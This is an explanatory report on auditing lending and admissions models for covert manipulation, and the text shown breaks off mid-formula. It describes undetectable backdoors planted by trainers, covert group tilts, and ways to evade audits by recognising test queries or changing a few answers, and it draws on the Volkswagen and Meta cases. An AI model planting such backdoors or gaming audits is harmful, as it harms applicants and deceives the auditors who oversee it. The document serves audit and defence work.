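# Auditing machine learning models used for admissions and lending decisions against covert manipulation

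## How can the trainer of an admissions or lending model influence its decisions covertly?

Many lenders use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, and colleges have brought similar tools into admissions. A model's behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a developer. The developer runs a training procedure over thousands or millions of past cases, which adjusts the model until its outputs fit the recorded results. Often a vendor, a contractor or another team in the same firm trained the model, and the people who use it had no part in making it.

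Whoever trains a model influences its decisions, and most of that influence is legitimate and necessary. Influence is covert when it is deliberate and the trainer or user of the model hides it from people entitled to know about it. For example, a model might approve every applicant who has paid someone at the vendor, or secretly put applicants from certain districts at a disadvantage. Auditing for covert influence differs from auditing for mistakes because someone is trying to keep the influence hidden.

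The trainer controls how the model is made. The deployer is the lender or college that uses the model to decide about applicants. The applicant supplies the data and is affected by the decision. The auditor checks the model and may be the deployer's own validation staff, a hired firm, a regulator or an academic researcher. A bank that builds its own model is both trainer and deployer. At a vendor, a single engineer may manipulate the model without the employer's knowledge.

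### How a scoring model is made and used

Consumer credit is the simplest case. The trainer starts with a file of past loans. Each record holds what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, existing debts, the amount requested) and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The trainer sets part of the file aside and runs the training procedure on the rest. For each loan, the procedure computes a prediction, compares it with the outcome, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many passes, the model fits the past loans well and can also make predictions for people not in the file.

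The records put aside are the held-out data. Because the model was not trained on them, its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on future applicants who resemble past ones. A careful buyer keeps its own held-out set and never shows it to the vendor. Testing the model on that set is a good way to measure how often it errs on ordinary cases.

The model usually outputs a score, such as an estimated 6% chance of default. The lender uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. It might approve everyone below 8% and refuse the rest or pass them to a human underwriter. A college can do the same with a predicted chance of graduating. It can also train a model on its own past admission decisions, but that model predicts what earlier readers would have done with the file rather than how the student would fare.

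Wrongful refusals are much harder to notice in ordinary business than wrongful approvals, whatever caused them, because a lender learns how a loan turns out only if it makes the loan. If the model approves a bad borrower, the default eventually appears in the accounts, but if it rejects a good one, there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake. Colleges likewise don't learn how the applicants they reject would have done there.

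Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, can influence a decision without a score or cut-off. A loan officer may have one summarise a file or draft a credit memo and then decide personally. The wording of the memo can sway the officer, so a party that controls the model has some influence over the decision.

At every step, the trainer makes choices that the deployer cannot easily see, such as which past loans to include in the training data, what counts as a bad outcome, and which of several finished versions to deliver. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can also replace it after delivery, possibly without the deployer noticing.

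### Who uses such models, and who supplies them

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 352 financial firms worldwide, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. About 54% of the firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, and about 63% had workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained by companies such as OpenAI and Google and adapted by others. A model used by one of those 63% may therefore have had two trainers, the company that first trained it and a software vendor that adapted it, with neither the vendor nor the lender having observed the original training.

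The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks use AI in some form. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate figure for it. *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story in The Daily Record, reports that AI use in the United States is spreading from virtual assistants to credit underwriting, and that examiners now ask banks to map their use of AI in lending. In the trade publication PYMNTS, *FinTechs Bet on AI and Lending to Drive Modernization* (2026) reports that banks are buying technology and adding AI to defined credit workflows, and *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that they use AI to score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

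The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, measured the share of firms' AI systems that comes from outside suppliers. These suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% two years earlier, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Across all systems, the share was 39%, up from 17% in 2022. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the third-party systems they used, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead. This reliance is a concern if the vendor might covertly influence decisions, because the assurance comes from the party whose conduct is in question.

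These numbers cover every kind of financial AI, not only credit. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and they were describing themselves, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. The rise from 35% to 53% seems too large to be noise alone, but the exact percentages could easily be off by several points.

*Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) covers a report by the advocacy group Student Defense and describes AI as present in almost every part of college operations, including admissions. *3 Questions for EdVisorly’s Manny Smith* (Kim, 2026) interviews the head of a company that sells AI for enrolment work, a field in which colleges have to evaluate transcripts and award transfer credit. A transcript tool can affect who meets the requirements even though it doesn't make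 admissions decisions, and an applicant whose credits it misread might never learn why they were rejected. *House committee investigating how AI affects college admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an inquiry into AI in admissions.

An institution that buys a model gives the vendor control over it but keeps most of the responsibility for its decisions. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, says lenders should ask any vendor of underwriting tools what data it trained on and how the tool reaches its results, because the firm that uses the tool is responsible for what it does. McKenzie (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, that banks are accountable for decision systems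 they did not design and cannot inspect.

The parties do not agree on this allocation of responsibility. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors did, and firms and vendors more often wanted to settle it case by case. Vendors were also about half as likely as regulators to count consumer protection and bias among the main risks (21% against 41%). These results suggest that a deployer should not expect its vendor to look very hard for a problem whose consequences would fall on the deployer, though they do not suggest that vendors cheat.

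### A lender with 100,000 applications a year

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and uses a vendor's model to decide them. 80,000 applicants belong to group A and 20,000 to group B, where the groups might differ by race, sex or national origin. The lender approves 40,000 people (50%) from group A and 9,000 (45%) from group B.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates:

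gap = (approved in A ÷ applicants in A) − (approved in B ÷ applicants in B)

Here the gap is 50% − 45%, or 5 percentage points. It is easy to compute from a record of decisions and group membership, without knowing how the model works. But it is a crude measure, since five points might reflect discrimination, a real difference in incomes, or both. And because the gap compares totals, two models with the same gap can approve quite different people within each group.

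The auditor's access determines what else they can find out about this lender. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit applications and see the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model and, in the fullest case, also the training code, training data and logs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses the two terms to describe what the person checking the model can do. Other writers on security often use them to describe what an attacker can do.

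The deployer may have only black-box access to the model. If the vendor hosts the model and the lender sends applications over the internet, the lender's validation staff cannot inspect the model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links black-box access and full access to two reasons for outsourcing. A company without machine learning staff hands over its data, accepts whatever kind of model it gets back and tests it on new cases. A company that has the expertise but lacks the computing power can specify the model and training procedure in advance and examine the result in detail. The second company can question the result much more effectively, but it has still let someone else run the training.

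### The bank and its outside trainer

Goldwasser and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds that it is as accurate as Snoogle promised.

Snoogle, however, has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs chosen by someone who knows the secret. It then sells what Goldwasser and colleagues call a "profile-cleaning" service. A paying customer learns how to make a trivial change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the classifier to approve the loan. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai described the same idea to Quanta Magazine as friends learning how to "slightly perturb your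 data to get favorable treatment".

A backdoored model passes the accuracy test because held-out records are a sample of ordinary applications, which almost never contain the secret change. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, a backdoored model must look like an honestly trained one, so it must be about as accurate, and the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour must be vanishingly rare among natural ones.

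Even after the model goes into use, a lender that watches only its totals is very unlikely to notice a few bought approvals. Suppose 50 people a year buy approvals at the lender described above, making up 0.05% of its applications. If all of them belong to group A, the demographic parity gap changes by about 0.06 percentage points. If 5% of the lender's 49,000 borrowers normally default, and all 50 buyers default as well, yearly defaults rise from 2,450 to 2,500. Chance alone would change the yearly number by about that much (the standard deviation is 48 if borrowers default independently), and a change in the economy would move it further.

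In the scheme Goldwasser and colleagues describe, whoever holds the secret can obtain whichever output they want, so a dishonest trainer could use it to refuse people as well as to approve them. They also prove that one of their constructions has a property they call non-replicability, meaning that somebody who has seen altered applications still cannot work out how to alter a new one. This could add to the trainer's motive, because customers could not resell the method and the trainer would remain its only seller.

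The bank and Snoogle are hypothetical. Goldwasser and colleagues show what a dishonest trainer could do, and they prove that for some kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test would reveal the backdoor. Their proof is little evidence of whether any vendor has done this to a lender or a college. Quanta Magazine judged the results to be mainly of theoretical interest for now, while Ishai expected them to matter in practice eventually, as most theoretical advances in cryptography do.

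### Three forms of covert influence

A trainer can covertly influence decisions in three ways: by favouring or disfavouring chosen applicants, by biasing the model for or against a whole group, and by manipulating audits. Snoogle's scheme favours chosen applicants. It benefits the trainer, or a rogue employee of the trainer, and the applicants who pay. The deployer is a victim because the model it paid for leads it to make loans it would otherwise have refused, and it would conclude from its own records that the model works. In admissions, the harm to other applicants is more visible, because a college has a limited number of places and each one sold is denied to someone else.

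A trainer could also use this control over individual decisions to harm a chosen applicant, for example to block a business rival's loan or settle a grudge. The target will not willingly make the secret change to the application, so in Goldwasser and colleagues' scheme someone else with access to the file, such as a broker, would have to make it. The deployer loses a good customer without knowing it. Because refused applicants leave no repayment record, this interference could go on for a long time.

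A group tilt needs no secret input. It gives ordinary applicants from one group slightly worse or better scores because someone wanted that result. Suppose a tilt lowers the approval rate of group B at the example lender from 45% to 42%. The gap between the groups grows from 5 points to 8, and 600 people a year lose loans they would have received. Unlike the sale of 50 approvals, this change is visible to anyone who computes approval rates by group. However, about two-thirds of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey did not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination.

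The deployer may well be responsible for a group tilt. A lender might regard some group as costly to serve, though the law (in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act) bars it from refusing people on that ground. A college might want more or fewer students of some background than it acknowledges in its published policy. Either could ask a vendor for a model with the tilt it wants, or choose such a model from several candidates without disclosing why. The deployer then benefits by deceiving applicants and the regulator. A vendor can also tilt a model for its own commercial or political reasons and deceive the deployer too, although the deployer still has to answer for the decisions. If the vendor sells the same model to many lenders, the tilt affects all of their applicants.

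Audit manipulation means giving an auditor different answers from those that real applicants get. It doesn't change any loan decision by itself, but it hides something else, most obviously a tilt for or against a group. It benefits whoever would have failed an honest audit, and it deceives both the auditor and everyone who relies on the clean report. The deployer is usually a suspect because it is the one being audited, but a vendor could also deceive the deployer's own validators by supplying a well-behaved model for the trial period and a different one afterwards.

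These cases differ in whether an auditor should rely on the lender's help. A lender whose vendor sells approvals wants the truth as much as the auditor does, and its logs and staff can help the investigation. But a lender that ordered the model to favor or disfavor a group controls those same logs, and often the auditor's access to the model. The auditor will seldom know at the start which kind of lender it is dealing with.

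### Accidental bias and gaming

A model can treat a group badly even if nobody intended it. If a college trains a model on its past admission decisions and the people who made them were prejudiced, the model will reproduce the prejudice. If a lender leaves race out of the data but keeps the postcode, the postcode may carry much of the same information. The resulting gap in approval rates can be as large as a deliberate one and harm applicants just as much. Covert manipulation differs in being intended and concealed, and approval rates can't show either. A gap of 8 points needs an explanation, but to learn whether it was deliberate, an auditor needs other evidence, such as records of who chose the training data and what they knew about its effects.

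Applicants also try to game models without the trainer's help. A borrower might pay down a credit card the week before applying, or a student might hire a coach who knows which phrases score well. Gaming can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, anyone who learns the method can use it, and the deployer can often respond by changing which factors the model uses. A backdoor differs because the trainer plants it and only people who know the secret can use it.

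In a single case, deliberate manipulation and ordinary fragility can look alike. Researchers have known for years that honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs where a tiny, well-chosen change flips the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as widespread. If changing the requested amount by a few cents turns one refusal into an approval, an auditor cannot conclude that the vendor was dishonest, because the model may simply be fragile at that point.

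## What can be learned by testing the model from outside?

An auditor with black-box access can submit thousands of applications, record the decisions and look for patterns. All the calculations in this section assume that the model produces the same decisions for the auditor as it would for a real applicant. A dishonest deployer can break that assumption, but even when it holds, some kinds of covert influence are easy to find this way and others are impossible to find.

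### Accuracy and rare behaviour

Most buyers begin by measuring accuracy on held-out data. If the model classifies about 90% of 10,000 held-out loans correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.6 percentage points either way, which is small enough to expose a vendor who oversold the product. But the 50 bought approvals at the example lender can lower accuracy by at most 0.05 points. Even the tilt that denies loans to 600 people in group B changes only 0.6% of decisions, and an auditor who looks at total accuracy could easily miss it.

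The auditor can instead search for the odd behaviour itself. If it affects a share p of inputs, each randomly drawn input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To make this chance 95%, the auditor needs about 3/p tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

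| Share of inputs affected | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (the bought approvals) | 99.3% | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 3,000,000 |

If 10,000 tests show no sign of the hidden behaviour, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 3 inputs in 10,000. At a lender with 100,000 applications a year, it could still affect up to 30 of them.

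The top row of the table makes detection look easier than it is. A sample of 6,000 real applications would probably include a bought approval, but the auditor would see nothing to mark it as bought. If the auditor makes up the applications, or draws them from a year before anyone began selling approvals, the sample will almost certainly contain no bought approvals.

Outside testing cannot find a behaviour that needs a secret key. Suppose an input triggers the behaviour only by matching a 128-bit secret, a common length for cryptographic keys. Then p is about 3 in 10³⁹, and finding the behaviour would take about 3/p, or 10³⁹, tests. At a billion tests a second, that is some 3 × 10²² years. Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues proved also holds against efficient testers who do this. An auditor with only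 outside access should therefore not certify that a model has no backdoor, however many tests it passes.

### Comparing approval rates by group

Outside testing is much better at finding influence that affects many people. To compare two groups' approval rates, p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many applicants from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula uses the usual values of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% when the true rates are equal, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For rates of 60% and 55%, it gives about 1,530 applicants per group. For 60% and 59%, it gives about 38,000 per group, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between the rates.

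The example lender has only 20,000 applicants a year from group B and approves 45% of them. An auditor who compares one year with the next can reliably detect a fall in that rate of about 1.4 percentage points (280 people) or more. If manipulation made the model reject 200 applicants it would otherwise have approved, the auditor could well mistake the fall for chance.

Auditors usually want to compare more than two groups, and each added comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. According to Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, an auditor who checks 20 subgroups of a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Standard corrections reduce these false alarms but also make real gaps harder to detect. In a small group, finding no significant gap may only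 mean that the test was weak, so Chhun and colleagues advise auditors to report the smallest difference they could have detected. This seems especially important for covert influence, since a trainer who wants to hurt a small group benefits if the test is unlikely to detect the harm.

The auditor may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race or sex, so auditors estimate them from names and addresses. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues used such estimates in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) and warned that the estimates may considerably understate racial gaps.

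Many US lenders already run tests of this kind. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Staff at regulated lenders described reviewing a model's inputs, checking whether any closely tracks race or another protected characteristic, and comparing outcomes across groups for the riskiest models. The details varied widely between firms. A lender that buys its model can review the inputs only if the supplier discloses them.

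### Matched pairs

An auditor can rule out innocent explanations of a gap, such as different incomes, by submitting matched pairs of applications that are identical except in one field. If the decision changes, that field must have caused the change.

Pairs also give an auditor more information per query. Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's college. The model makes the same decision for both applicants in 1,900 pairs. In 65 it approves only the graduate of college X, and in 35 only the graduate of college Y. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, ignores the 1,900 and compares the 65–35 split with 100 flips of a fair coin, which would give a split at least that uneven less than 0.5% of the time. The two approval rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, which an auditor couldn't distinguish from noise using two separate samples of 2,000 people. *Counterfactual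 Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which concerns hiring software, points out that auditors lose this advantage when they feed paired data into general-purpose fairness toolkits, because none is designed for pairs.

A single changed decision proves that the model uses the field. To test statistically whether the field consistently pushes decisions in one direction, the auditor needs enough changed decisions. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) applied McNemar's test to models that predict reoffending and found that some produced very few changed decisions. Even if each direction were equally likely, five changed decisions would all go the same way about 6% of the time. An auditor who can also see scores can partly avoid this problem, because a field may shift the score in every pair but rarely move it across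 the cut-off.

Outsiders have used this method on real lenders. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US nonprofit, tested Upstart, an online lender that considered applicants' education. The group could apply and receive loan offers on the company's website (KPBS, 2020). According to Protect Borrowers' *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges*, Upstart charged a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Testing with a few invented borrowers can show that their prices differed, but not how many real customers paid more or whether anyone at the company wanted that result.

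Race is harder to test than college because a lender's model usually has no race field to change. Even when a dataset includes one, changing it alone can be misleading, because the model may be using other inputs that correlate with race, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) therefore matches each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances. It does not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the same person had their race been different. A stricter test that could show this would need a full account of how race affects every other input, which researchers seldom have. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles that found no study applying this stricter test to real credit data.

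### Comparison with a benchmark model

An auditor can also train a simple model on trusted data and compare its decisions with those of the vendor's model. A common choice is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The auditor knows exactly how the simple model works, so the cases where the two models disagree are a natural place to look for problems.

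Suppose the benchmark would refuse 4,000 of the 49,000 applicants whom the example lender's model approves, and all 50 people who bought approvals are among the 4,000. A reviewer who picks files at random will find an average of one bought approval in every 980 approved files, but one in every 80 files on which the models disagree. The reviewer still needs evidence from outside the model, such as a broker whose name keeps recurring, to tell the 50 from the other 3,950. Most disagreements will be innocent, because the vendor's model is probably more accurate than the benchmark and may be right about them. The method also fails if the benchmark rates the buyers as good risks, or if the auditor trains the benchmark on data that the vendor has already skewed.

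Coots and colleagues trained their own model as a benchmark to find out why a US online lending platform earned different returns from different groups of borrowers. They had data on 79,251 personal loans made through the platform in 2019, including every input to its risk model, but the platform withheld the risk scores. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The benchmark model, trained on the same inputs without race or sex, underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. As a check, they compared borrowers who had received the same interest rate from the platform. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same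 errors.

Coots and colleagues had no reason to tilt their model, yet it developed the same skew, so the inputs and past loans may be enough to explain the skew without any intent to manipulate. They write that such errors need not mean the developer was negligent. If a benchmark model trained honestly on the same data had shown no skew, the auditor would have had a much better reason to ask what the trainer did differently.

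Coots and colleagues compared profits because default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If more of one group's borrowers are close to 10%, that group will default more often even though everyone faced the same rule. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem, but it can't detect a lender that refuses minority applicants at random and then prices loans fairly for the rest, because refused applicants generate no profits to compare.

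### Active fairness auditing

An auditor may be able to measure a gap with fewer queries by choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this approach for estimating the demographic parity gap to within an error ε.

This auditor must know in advance the applicant population, including each person's group, and the model class, which is the family of models the trainer chose from. One such class is linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and approve any applicant whose total exceeds a cut-off. Knowing the class lets the auditor use each answer to learn about people the auditor hasn't asked about. If a linear classifier approves two applicants, it must also approve anyone whose figures lie on the straight line between theirs.

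The auditor keeps track of every model in the class that agrees with all the answers so far, and calculates the largest and smallest gaps among them. While those two gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor submits another application and eliminates the models that disagree with the answer. The best application to submit is the one that leaves the fewest further queries if the less helpful answer comes back. Once the two gaps are within 2ε of each other, the auditor stops and reports their midpoint. If ε is 1 point and the surviving models have gaps between 4 and 6 points, the auditor reports a gap of 5 points.

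Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the company can later switch to any other model from the same class that gives the same answers to the audit queries, and the new model's gap will still be within ε of the reported figure. The guarantee doesn't hold if the new model comes from outside the class. It also covers only the gap, so a vendor could still sell individual approvals.

Random sampling gives an accurate estimate but no such guarantee. Suppose an auditor of the example lender queries 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants in group B and the model approves 450. If the model class is flexible enough to allow any pattern of decisions, a later model could repeat those 1,000 answers and refuse all the group's other applicants, for an approval rate of 2.25%, or approve them all, for a rate of 97.25%.

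Yan and Zhang's theorems show when an auditor can use fewer queries by choosing them carefully than by sampling at random. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the model class. The procedure described above needs the fewest queries in the worst case of any deterministic procedure, but Yan and Zhang proved that, under standard assumptions, even approximating that number is computationally infeasible. They therefore designed a randomised procedure that uses more queries but is practical if the auditor can efficiently train models to fit chosen answers. They also showed that manipulation-proofness can require far more queries than accuracy. In one example, a handful of random queries estimates the gap to within 25 points, but a manipulation-proof audit needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the population.

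An auditor who needs only an accurate estimate can use far fewer queries than random sampling requires if the model is linear and each group's inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. With d inputs and an allowed error of ε, the number of queries is roughly the smaller of d and 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 30 inputs and an error of 1 percentage point, Yan and Zhang's procedure takes about 1,900 queries, whereas random sampling needs about 38,000 for 95% confidence when approval rates are near 50%. However, some of those 1,900 queries describe impossible applicants, with one input hundreds of thousands of standard deviations from the average, so the auditor would need a vendor willing to switch off the checks that normally reject such entries.

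Yan and Zhang also ran experiments with logistic regression on two small datasets, one of criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one of school students, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, their randomised procedure left the least room for the gap to change after the audit. One of the two active methods usually estimated the gap more accurately than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other.

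These results probably don't carry over to the more complex models that many lenders now use. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model class can fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries gives better protection than random sampling. With such a model class, an auditor can't use the answer about one applicant to predict the answer about the next. Their experiments on common models for tabular data, the kind of data in a loan file, confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit robustly. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far the gap can move after an audit with a limited number of queries, and found that more queries reduce this movement but don't eliminate it. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) adapts the approach to language models by computing a range for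 the gap and choosing queries to narrow it, though its tests involve toxic text and people's occupations rather than loans.

Active auditing could be well worth the effort for a simple scorecard whose form the vendor has disclosed, but an auditor facing a large neural network might as well sample at random and work on getting better access.

### What a gap reveals about intent

Even a large and statistically certain gap may be accidental. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several credit models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models received sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. Alcarva measured the impact ratio, the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio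 below 0.80 as a warning sign in hiring, and some lenders have adopted the rule. The example lender's ratio is 45% ÷ 50%, or 0.90.

| Model | Accuracy in ranking borrowers (AUC) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adversarial debiasing is a training method that penalises a model when its outputs reveal group membership. Another correction, which gives some past loans more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by about 0.011.

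If the advantaged group's approval rate is 50%, switching from logistic regression to the neural network lowers the other group's rate from 33.5% to 29%. That drop is bigger than the deliberate three-point tilt at the example lender, and the trainer could truthfully say that the neural network predicts better. Alcarva's data come from one lender, but large gaps are common elsewhere. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) trained standard classifiers on two widely used public datasets, without adding bias, and found impact ratios between 0.078 and 0.645.

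Chhun and colleagues point out that two training runs of the same model on the same data can produce different levels of bias, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights. They recommend repeating the training of the most critical systems to see how much the results vary. A trainer who wanted a biased model could also repeat the training and deliver the most biased version. An outside tester could not distinguish that model from one that became equally biased by chance.

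A gap should raise an auditor's suspicion only to the extent that tilted models show gaps more often than untilted ones do. For illustration, suppose an auditor initially thinks that 2% of vendors tilt their models, and that 60% of tilted models and 30% of untilted ones have a gap this large. Seeing the gap should then raise the auditor's estimate to about 4%. As long as large gaps are common among untilted models, measuring the gap alone cannot raise the estimate very far.

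Much can remain unsettled even when the company cooperates, as Upstart did. After the 2020 test, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. In its second report, the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White ones, but stated that this "does not, standing alone, demonstrate a fair lending violation", since the comparison didn't adjust for creditworthiness. At the end of its work, Relman Colfax (2024) reported no quantitative evidence that any input served as a close proxy for race or another protected characteristic. But it had identified an alternative model that had smaller gaps and would probably have been workable. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart announce final monitorship report* (2024), the monitor found no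 gaps in pricing, and Upstart adopted nearly all of its recommendations but rejected the alternative model. The two sides never resolved their disagreement about accuracy. Even a proven alternative wouldn't have shown what anyone at Upstart intended, because a developer may never have looked for one.

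## How can an auditor tell whether it gets the same answers as applicants?

A lender can manipulate an audit only if it recognises the auditor's applications, which is often easy. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance.

### Volkswagen and Meta

Neither of the following cases involves loans or college places, but in both a company knew how the authorities would check it.

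From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software recognised the sequence and switched the car into a mode that met the emissions limit. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

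The difference came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road in California with portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both had passed comfortably on the rollers at the California regulator's laboratory. The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

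The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had used software to cheat emissions tests, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies over about 590,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for such software to its routine oversight in September 2015, and a later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that had revealed the discrepancy.

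The Meta case is known from internal documents that Reuters described in a December 2025 investigation, republished as Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to see how many scams it contained. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to one document, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the staff went four days without finding any scams this way. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then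 used the tactic in other countries.

Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. If so, regulators and users saw the same thing for any given advertisement, but the regulators' searches no longer fairly represented the advertisements they had not searched for. Similarly, if an auditor used the same 400 test applicants every year, a lender could correct the decisions on those 400 and leave the rest of the model alone. The European Commission is still pursuing Meta over scam advertising in general. On 3 December 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that the company had broken EU law, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

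### How few answers a lender has to change

Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group, and will accept a demographic parity gap of up to 5 percentage points. The lender's model has a gap of 6 points on these applicants. Changing one refusal to an approval in the disadvantaged group raises that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point. The lender can therefore pass the audit by changing two answers, which lowers the measured gap to 5 points.

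Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proved the general rule:

changes needed ≥ (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit

An audit with a small minority group is even easier to cheat. If the 400 applications follow the example lender's mix of 80% group A and 20% group B, only 80 come from group B. Each changed answer then moves group B's rate by 1.25 points, so a single change is enough. The deliberate tilt described earlier widened that lender's gap from 5 points to 8. Hiding the tilt would take six changed answers in the balanced audit and three in the unbalanced one.

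An auditor can try to catch these changes with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. Suppose the lender changes m of the n answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised. A single canary then exposes the lender with probability qm/n, because the lender must fail to recognise it and must also have picked it for a change. With k canaries, the chance that at least one exposes the lender is

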